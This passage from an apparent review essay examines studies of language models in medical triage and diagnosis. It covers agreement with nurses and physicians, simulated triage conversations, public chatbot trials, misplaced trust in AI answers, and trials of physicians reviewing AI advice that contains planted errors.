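All these percentages measure agreement with a physician, who may be wrong or may have seen something the model was not given. In Istanbul, nobody checked how often two physicians would have chosen the same level.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, checked some of their labels. Nurses at three South Korean hospitals had triaged the patients on a five-level national scale. Emergency physicians reviewed 50 of the cases without seeing the nurses' levels and agreed with the nurses on 46. In the other four, the physicians considered the patient more urgent than the nurse had.

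In Istanbul, hospital admissions offer a partial check on whose triage levels were right. The hospital admitted 64 children, and the physicians had put 60 of them at level 2, so their labels did identify most of the seriously ill. Another 69 children whom the physicians put at level 2 went home. The nurses gave 81 of the level 2 children a less urgent level. Even if those 81 included all 69 who went home, the nurses under-triaged at least 12 children who were ill enough to be admitted, so their lower score reflects more than a difference of opinion with the physicians. ChatGPT missed 22 level 2 children and Grok missed 3, but those children could all have gone home. The check isn't fully independent, because physicians also decide whom to admit.

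In Thessaloniki, the models also predicted which patients the physicians would admit. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly identifying about 75% of the admitted patients and 76% of the others. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, although it and the other six models all tended to assign more urgent levels than the physicians did. A model can therefore seem cautious in triage and still predict discharge for most of the patients whom physicians would admit. Nobody followed these patients up, so a prediction of discharge would count as correct even if the patient went home and collapsed the next day.

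### Reading what patients and nurses say

Lee and colleagues also came closer to a triage nurse's work by having their models read transcripts of 1,057 real triage conversations from 2022. The models had to separate urgent patients (level 3) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). The study excluded patients at levels 1 and 2 because asking them for consent could have delayed their treatment.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy with a simple instruction, 73.8%. But nurses had classed 72.0% of the patients as urgent, so a program that called everyone urgent would have scored nearly the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash did distinguish between patients, since 94% of those it called urgent were urgent according to the nurses, but it called 32% of the urgent patients non-urgent. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 91% of the urgent patients, but it also called 77% of the non-urgent patients urgent.

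The transcripts included vital signs only when someone mentioned them aloud, and no clinician triaged the patients from the same transcripts. The study therefore shows that real conversations are difficult for these models, but not how difficult they would be for a nurse working only from the transcripts.

### A conversation in five pieces

In a September 2026 study, Srirag and colleagues tested how a model's judgment changes as a conversation unfolds. They used a language model to turn 425 emergency records that already had an ESI level into conversations between a nurse and a patient, each about 20 turns long. They then tested six models in several ways.

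1. The model read the finished record and assigned an ESI level.
2. It read the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, and assigned a level. It did so again after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns.
3. The researchers repeated this after deleting, moving or shuffling parts of the conversation.
4. At each of the five points, the model could either commit to a level or wait for more. By the end it had to choose.

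Three clinicians did the commit-or-wait test on 50 of the conversations. The table shows how closely each model's triage levels matched those in the original records, measured by weighted kappa.

| Model | Finished record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Commit or wait (50 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
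| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |

The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 in the commit-or-wait test. The abstract gives the highest score as 0.929, but the paper's table has 0.943. The clinicians usually waited until late in the conversation, while most models committed after a quarter or half of the remaining turns.

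Answering too early can't explain the whole gap. When the models had to read the whole conversation, they still did much worse than on the finished record, and five of the six had a lower kappa at the end than after the first four turns. The drop was statistically clear only for the two Qwen models, so the safer conclusion is that the extra turns did not help, rather than that they did harm.

The models could find the relevant facts. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the part of the conversation after the opening complaint, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per level 1 patient and 1.8 per level 5 patient. But for the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level, *p*, fell as the conversation went on. Surprisal, −ln *p*, rose by between 0.74 and 1.82, equivalent to *p* falling to between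 a half and a sixth of its earlier value. A model that grows more confident in a wrong level would produce this pattern even if its final answers hardly changed.

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the opening complaint. Deleting it lowered kappa after the first stretch of conversation, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. These results don't quite fit what psychologists call "anchoring", a tendency to hold on to whatever came first. When the researchers moved the opening complaint to the end, the models did about as well as before once they had read everything. Removing it altogether lowered kappa after the full conversation by only 0.01 to 0.09. The models could often infer the complaint from what the patient said later.

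The models may instead decide mainly by the type of complaint, wherever it appears, and give too little weight to details that make one case of chest pain more dangerous than another. Most of their answers were level 2 or 3, and every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every stage. They also agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so taking a vote among several models wouldn't solve the problem.

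### How far to trust the gap

Several features of the study may have widened the large gap between 0.295 and roughly 0.9. The program that wrote the 50 simulated conversations started each one from a record with a known triage level. The clinicians' agreement with those levels matches or exceeds the best that other studies have found between people using the ESI. The simulated patients may therefore give clearer hints about their urgency than real patients do, and clinicians may have noticed hints that the models missed. Having roughly equal numbers of patients at each level can also raise kappa for a good triager, and it penalises a model that mostly answers 2 or 3.

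The models did much better on a separate set of 50 conversations written by two experienced clinicians. After the whole conversation, kappa ranged from 0.481 for GPT-5.5 to 0.629 for Gemma 4 31B. More conversation still brought no clear improvement, so the central finding held here too. The three clinicians did not take the commit-or-wait test on this set. The clinician results also come from only those three people, who became co-authors of the paper.

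The main runs did not use extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. With it switched on, all six models had a lower kappa after the whole simulated conversation. Claude's fell from 0.346 to 0.289.

The instructions may be partly responsible. They told the models to move a level 3 patient up to level 2 if any vital sign was outside the limits, while the ESI handbook only asks the nurse to reconsider. A model that reasons carefully from this stricter rule could disagree with nurses more often. The stricter rule can't explain why the models did so much better with finished records, because those runs used the same rules.

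### What a finished record already contains

Brodeur and colleagues found that a model outperformed physicians, while Srirag and colleagues found that physicians outperformed a model by a wide margin. The tasks, models and reference standards all differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But Srirag and colleagues also found that the same model did far better with a record than with a conversation based on it.

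A hypothetical patient says his back hurts and talks about his mattress, last week's gardening and his brother's slipped disc. The nurse also learns that the pain started suddenly while he was sitting still and that he has high blood pressure. She writes "sudden severe back pain at rest, hypertension" and leaves out the rest. Anyone who reads the note can suspect a torn aorta. The nurse has already decided which facts matter, and a model given her note benefits from that decision.

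The note may also reflect the nurse's conclusion. A nurse who believes a patient is seriously ill is likely to record the facts that support this. She then assigns the triage level that the study counts as correct. A model can agree with her partly because she chose facts that support her answer. In Boston, the model received the nurse's urgency level directly.

These results help show what clinicians contribute. The models weighed facts quite well once a person had selected them, which fits Meehl's old finding that people are better at collecting information than at combining it. They did worse when the same facts were scattered through a conversation. Even in the conversations, the simulated nurse had already asked the questions, and none of these tests required the model to decide what to ask next, as a chatbot must when it is alone with a patient.

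High scores on hospital records therefore best support having a nurse interview the patient and write the note before a model suggests a triage level. If software also does the interview and writes the note, the clinician who approves the result no longer does the part of the job that these studies suggest is most valuable.

### Making a model follow the nurses' guidelines

Telephone nurses follow guidelines that require them to check for specific warning signs, which helps them avoid fixating on the caller's opening complaint. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a language model perform the same checks, using GPT-5.2 and 314 guidelines for adults who call outside office hours.

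1. The model reads a nurse's intake note and extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search narrows the guidelines to a few candidates, from which the model picks one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. One question, for example, asks whether the patient is vomiting blood, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.
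4. A fixed rule selects the most urgent disposition for which any answer was yes.

The model never chooses the disposition itself, although a "yes" can redirect it to a more suitable guideline. On 566 written scenarios with 14 possible dispositions, the system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the same model chose a disposition directly. Most of the difference came from over-triage, which fell from 44% to 2%. If the remaining errors were all under-triage, that rate also fell, from roughly 9% to 3%.

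On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system scored 98% and a panel of five telephone nurses scored 94.4%. With so few scenarios, the difference is too small to show that the system was better. The comparison also comes from the nurses' work validating the scenarios, so it was not independent.

The comparison with the unaided model is less impressive than it looks. The team that owns the guidelines wrote each scenario to test a particular guideline question, and the correct answer was whatever the guideline prescribed. An unaided model that recommended an emergency department when the guideline prescribed seeing a doctor within hours was marked wrong, even if many physicians would have given the same advice. The test shows that the system follows the guidelines very faithfully, but not whether it would make patients safer.

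Janiszewski and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. They built the system at Vstorm, a software company and development partner of the guidelines' owner. They have released the 50-scenario subset, so others can check that part of the evaluation.

If the results hold up elsewhere, the system would make a clinician's review easier. A nurse could see which question had produced the recommendation and check that answer with the patient, instead of judging a paragraph of fluent advice. She would also have to check for anything the note leaves out, because the system treats it as absent.

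## Trials in which members of the public consult a chatbot

People at home must decide what to type and how to interpret the reply without a nurse to pick out the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

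The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and had to act as the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold and tinnitus to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario mixed the symptoms with details of the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

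They then chose the service they needed on a five-step scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three physicians had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other physicians, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and participants got credit for naming any one of them.

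The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
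|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users, and 43.0% of answers were right overall. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). That implies a rate of roughly 45% for the control group, compared with about a third for the chatbot users.

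The best-known result is the drop in naming a condition, from about 95% to about a third. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since any one match counted and a longer list is more likely to contain a match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

The choice of service matters more for triage, and accuracy on it fell much less, from an average of 56.3% for the models alone to at most 44.2% for the people using them. For Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong service in about 44% of answers, counting those one step off as wrong, so better conversations alone would not have made them good at triage.

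Participants in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than physicians had chosen. GPT-4o users leaned slightly more toward urgent care than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial gives no sign that chatbots made people underestimate urgency more than a web search did, but it doesn't show that they helped either.

### Where the answers got lost

The first three rows of the table show that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they had to rely on what a participant told them. Participants' final answers then seem to have omitted about half of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation.

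To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to a question from the model or on their own initiative. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

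The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. The paper's own figure is about users' first messages, and the paper attributes a good share of the mistakes to the models. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

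Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. A model that only answers such a question does not collect the rest of the history.

The second loss happened when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given 34%, so participants could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. One participant explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

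In one of the better conversations, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Such a correction depends on the user suspecting that the model is wrong.

Tests with simulated patients would have missed most of this. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. Their scores on a scenario only weakly predicted how real people would do on it. This is also a reason for caution about Srirag and colleagues' simulated conversations, since real patients may be harder to understand than a program told to stick to the facts.

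### Two descriptions of one headache

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which can kill within hours. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o, and The Star prints both exchanges.

The first participant described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. It advised seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

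The second participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that the cause could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage and told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

Andrew Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". The word "suddenly" is short but medically important, because a headache that reaches full strength almost at once is one of the main warning signs of a bleed around the brain. Only the second participant mentioned this sign, so a physician who read both messages might well have been more alarmed by the second.

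The first answer was still bad. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light should raise the possibility of meningitis however the headache began, and GPT-4o's other reply did mention it. The first answer also left out an obvious follow-up question.

The pair is a good illustration but weak evidence about wording. Each participant got one reply, and a model can answer the same message differently another time. To show that the word "suddenly" made the difference, someone would have to submit both messages many times.

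### What a clinician would have asked

A GP who heard the first description would probably ask when the headache started and how long it took to become this bad. The student would then remember that it came on during the film. He left this out because he had no reason to think it mattered more than the pain itself. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a National Public Radio report, Bean makes the same point, that doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients might not realise they should mention.

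Clinicians can also address the second loss by giving one recommendation instead of a list of possibilities and asking the patient to say back what they are going to do. If the student says he would rather wait until morning, a GP can insist that he go to hospital, explain what a bleed does, and find out who can take him. GPT-4o's first reply left it to the student to decide whether his headache had "persisted".

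Bean and colleagues did not test whether a clinician would have closed the gap, because their trial had no group of participants who talked to a nurse or physician. They also didn't report how often a physician outside the panel would have chosen the agreed service, so we don't know what a good score on these scenarios would be. Ranji, an expert in diagnosis, discusses the trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and gives the reasonable opinion that clinicians currently have "the upper hand" in real-world triage. He writes that practicing clinicians work out diagnoses from incomplete accounts every day.

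The Danish telephone study comes closer to measuring a clinician's interview, because GPs and nurses questioned real callers. But it differs from the Oxford trial in its callers, scale and definition of an error, and no chatbot took the same calls.

The register entry for another trial, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes randomly assigning lay people to use DeepSeek or a search engine and comparing their decisions with those doctors would make. This comparison would supply the missing benchmark for decisions, but it would measure how well doctors interview patients only if they had to question someone instead of reading the case.

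### Trust in good and bad answers

In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing a service and worse at naming a condition, yet at the end they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes. People evidently can't judge from a conversation with a chatbot whether it has helped them.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) looked at this more directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 56% of the AI answers as high and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people who didn't know where the answers came from each rated ten answers, imagining that they had asked the questions themselves.

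| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Readers trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the physicians' answers. They rated the less accurate AI answers about the same as the physicians' and said they were about as likely to follow them. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a physician or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

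Readers' ratings did favor the more accurate answers, so they had some sense of quality. But they rejected only 13% of the less accurate answers, along with 5% of the accurate ones. Someone who consults a chatbot alone is its only reviewer, so the earlier formula for reviewers applies, with *d* at 13% and *f* at 5%. Even if every rejection of a bad answer led to a good one, such a reader would improve only on a model that errs on more than about 28% of questions, as GPT-3 did. With a model that errs on 10%, readers who rejected answers on their own judgment would do more harm than good.

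The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. An answer counted as less accurate even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so many of these answers may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. The differences in the last row of the table were not statistically significant, and the ratings don't measure whether a visit would have been unnecessary, so they are weak evidence for the abstract's warning that people would seek unnecessary medical attention. The HealthTap physicians wrote briefly and often carelessly, and participants found their answers harder to understand, which could explain much of the answers' lower rating.

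GPT-3 is also old. Its successors make fewer errors but write more fluently, and I don't expect that fluency to make the remaining errors easier for a lay reader to spot.

People trust bad answers and pass over good ones because they cannot tell the two apart. The Oxford participants were given good suggestions but often chose others, while Shekar and colleagues' readers accepted nearly every answer.

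### Chatbots that ask first

If missing facts are half of the problem, a chatbot that asks for them should do better, but most don't ask unprompted. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people in the US discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version that the team, at Google, had tuned to ask clarifying questions. The standard version asked one in 8% of its first replies, and the tuned version did so in 88%.

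People found the tuned chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which one to use next time. The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show that the advice was better.

In an earlier round of the same research, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions when they came within or after a long answer. One participant took them for rhetorical questions "for me to ask myself". A patient on the telephone is unlikely to overlook a nurse's question, because the nurse waits for the reply.

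*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, did measure accuracy, and on a much larger scale. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. In the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, two with the standard questions that medical students learn and two with questions the model chose. Every version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers compared with the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a clinician.

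The chatbot versions that interviewed people were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let people lead the conversation. The right diagnosis was among the first five for 77.5% of people who got the standard questions and 72.1% of those who got the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that having the chatbot ask questions improves its accuracy. They also suggest that much of what a clinician does when taking a history can be written as a list of questions for software to ask.

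Clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists did worse than the chatbot, whose odds of producing a correct list were 2.56 times theirs. They did about as well as the chatbot on conversations where they felt confident about the diagnosis. But they could not question the patients. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the effect is probably subtle, because the chatbot also did better on the conversations that clinicians rated as most complete. That comparison covers only the interviews that went well, so it doesn't show what a clinician would have found out in the others.

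In work by Tu and colleagues, a conversational AI elicited symptoms from trained actors about as fully as clinicians did. This is the right kind of comparison, but an actor who has studied a case may be easier to interview than a frightened person who has not.

*SymptomAI* scored the diagnoses on the chatbot's list. It did not score dispositions or what participants concluded from the list, which are the two things that matter most for triage. It therefore shows an improvement in the first loss that Bean and colleagues found, but does not measure the second.

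The accuracy figures also cover only the 1,228 of the 13,917 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. Some of them already had the diagnosis when they opened the app and could describe their illness with it in mind. Anyone who never saw a clinician because the chatbot reassured them would be missing from the comparison.

### Has the gap narrowed?

According to The Star, OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by saying that it has phased out the version tested and that its current models are much better at health questions. A spokesperson said they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own claims, and the rate of follow-up questions could still be low if the earlier rate was very low.

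The objection is still fair. Some models tested in 2026 did very well on written emergencies, such as the four that missed none in the urology test, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged in about half of its answers to the clear emergencies in its main test. A better model also doesn't necessarily lead its users to better decisions. If the model improves but its conversations with users don't, the gap between how well it performs alone and how well people perform with it grows. Bean and colleagues raise this possibility.

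Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. This could bias the result in either direction. Someone with a real headache knows how it began without checking a text, and has more reason to persist than a participant paid £2.25. But they may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type, and they have to describe their symptoms without a clear written account to work from.

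Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to comparing chatbots with doctors. He told National Public Radio that care is expensive and hard to get, and that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing". The trial doesn't contradict him, because every group had something to consult. It does show that the chatbots of 2024 added no measurable benefit for people who can use a search engine and a good public health website.

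Based on these trials, the gap has probably narrowed, at least for diagnosis, when a chatbot interviews the user before answering. We still don't know whether people now choose the right level of care more often. Finding out would require a trial similar to the Oxford study but with current models, preferably including a group that talks to a nurse. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the Oxford team plans to repeat its study in other countries and languages, and over time.

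## Experiments in which clinicians check AI advice

People without medical training can rarely tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. Since late 2023, researchers have run randomised trials to test whether physicians are better at this. Physicians have done less well than one might expect. Nearly all of these trials use written cases and score diagnosis rather than triage.

### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

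In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT along with their usual references, while the rest could use only the references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

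The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, using a prompt the researchers had carefully refined.

The physicians never saw the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%, so the result doesn't show that they rejected correct advice. They wrote their own prompts, and 9 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, including poor prompts and physicians' attachment to their first impressions, and notes that the trial tested none of them. The trial shows that giving physicians access to a good model doesn't guarantee better answers, but it can't show how well they review a model's advice.

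The scoring probably also favored GPT-4. Only 4 of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for plausible diagnoses and the written evidence for and against them. An empty box scored zero, and a physician with ten minutes per case may leave some boxes empty, while a chatbot fills in every one. Clinicians had also prepared the case summaries, so GPT-4 did not have to collect facts from a patient.

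The same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024 and asked 92 physicians what they would do for the patients in five cases. This is closer to triage, since it concerns what should happen next. Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by about 6 percentage points, but this comparison doesn't show whether the physicians improved on GPT-4.

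### The same cases with a different workflow

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring scheme with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They replaced ordinary ChatGPT with a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with a physician. This version analysed the case, compared its analysis with the physician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised the diagnoses each had listed.

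A random group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered without AI, then pasted their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them. Their first answers also served as the baseline for physicians without AI.

| | Goh and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT (median) | Everett and colleagues, custom system (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
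| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the physician did |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

The custom system raised physicians' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points, although the AI's own score was no higher than before. Physicians in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots, which may explain some of the gain. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored about the same as the AI alone, so on average their review had no measurable effect on the quality of its advice. The AI-alone figure rests on only 30 answers, too few to detect a small effect either way.

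The most detailed results come from the physicians who answered first, but in that group the AI reviewed the physicians' answers. After the physicians read its comments, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The number of cases with full marks rose from 61 to 88 out of 146. Because 85 of the initial answers were imperfect, the AI could make some answers worse and still improve the results overall. A physician reviewing a very accurate model has far fewer errors to correct, so harmful changes are harder to offset.

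Physicians did not seem to notice when the AI had misled them. About 97% said its recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, although its advice lowered scores in 8% of the second-opinion cases. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study of 185 medical students, AI use made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped.

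Other researchers have changed the physicians' training or the timing of the advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* is a randomised trial of 60 physicians who had already received AI training. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. The researchers in that study interpret recent literature as suggesting that models help more when physicians have training or a collaborative workflow, and they report a sign of overreliance in their own results.

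### Errors planted in the advice

To measure how well physicians catch a model's errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. In a 2025 trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this by inserting the errors themselves.

Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult or ignore diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and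 about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large.

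The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore be help that the group given bad advice didn't receive, rather than harm from believing something false. Separating the two would require a group with no AI advice, which the trial didn't have.

The results do allow a rough estimate for the override condition, under which a reviewer must correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose both groups did equally well on the three cases with unchanged advice. Then physicians who received wrong advice still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time, since the average of 62% and 90.5% is about 76%. That is the correction rate, *d*. The spoiling rate, *f*, is 9.5%, the share of cases in which physicians with error-free advice chose a wrong diagnosis. Review reduces errors only if the model's error rate is above

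$$\frac{f}{d+f} = \frac{0.095}{0.62+0.095} \approx 13\%$$

Using the adjusted difference instead gives about 15%. These physicians would be much more accurate than a poor model. Half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, and the physicians still got 76% of the cases right. But with a model that errs on 5% of cases, the same physicians would get about 11% wrong.

This estimate is crude. Some physicians never looked at the advice, so part of the 9.5% reflects ordinary mistakes rather than rejected good advice. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. And a physician who finds something wrong in every second recommendation may have more reason to stay alert than a nurse who has approved 200 sensible ones in a row.

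Evidence from real consultations is less worrying. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had this help from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this test compares the notes in bulk, so it could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a bad suggestion.

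### Remedies for automation bias

Everett and colleagues tested one remedy, having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and it did not raise scores. The physicians who answered first scored 3 percentage points lower overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance, and 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

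That trial doesn't settle whether answering first protects clinicians from bad advice. Its AI was usually right, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with wrong advice, like that in Qazi's trial.

Everett and colleagues found that when physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, the AI tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A second opinion is worth less when the person giving it has read the first, so if a triage nurse records a level before seeing the model's, the software should withhold her level from the model until it has answered.

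Another idea is for the AI to explain its predictions so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Clinicians who also saw an explanation of each prediction scored 63.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used predictions rather than a chatbot's prose. A fluent written explanation could help clinicians more, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing.

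Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. A random half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation, derived from ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

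That is a useful gain, but it may shrink in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. But models share many of their natural mistakes, as Alur and colleagues found with chest X-rays and Srirag and colleagues with triage. When every model misses the same emergency, the traffic light will be green. The physicians also received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped.

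ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings were almost as high for its wrong triage answers as for its right ones, so they are of limited use for spotting errors, though they would be simpler to obtain than a clinician's review.

### An AI that takes the history and a physician who decides later

The experiments described so far gave physicians a complete case. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead tested an arrangement in which Google's g-AMIE software interviews the patient and a physician approves the result later. They call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be available during the interview.

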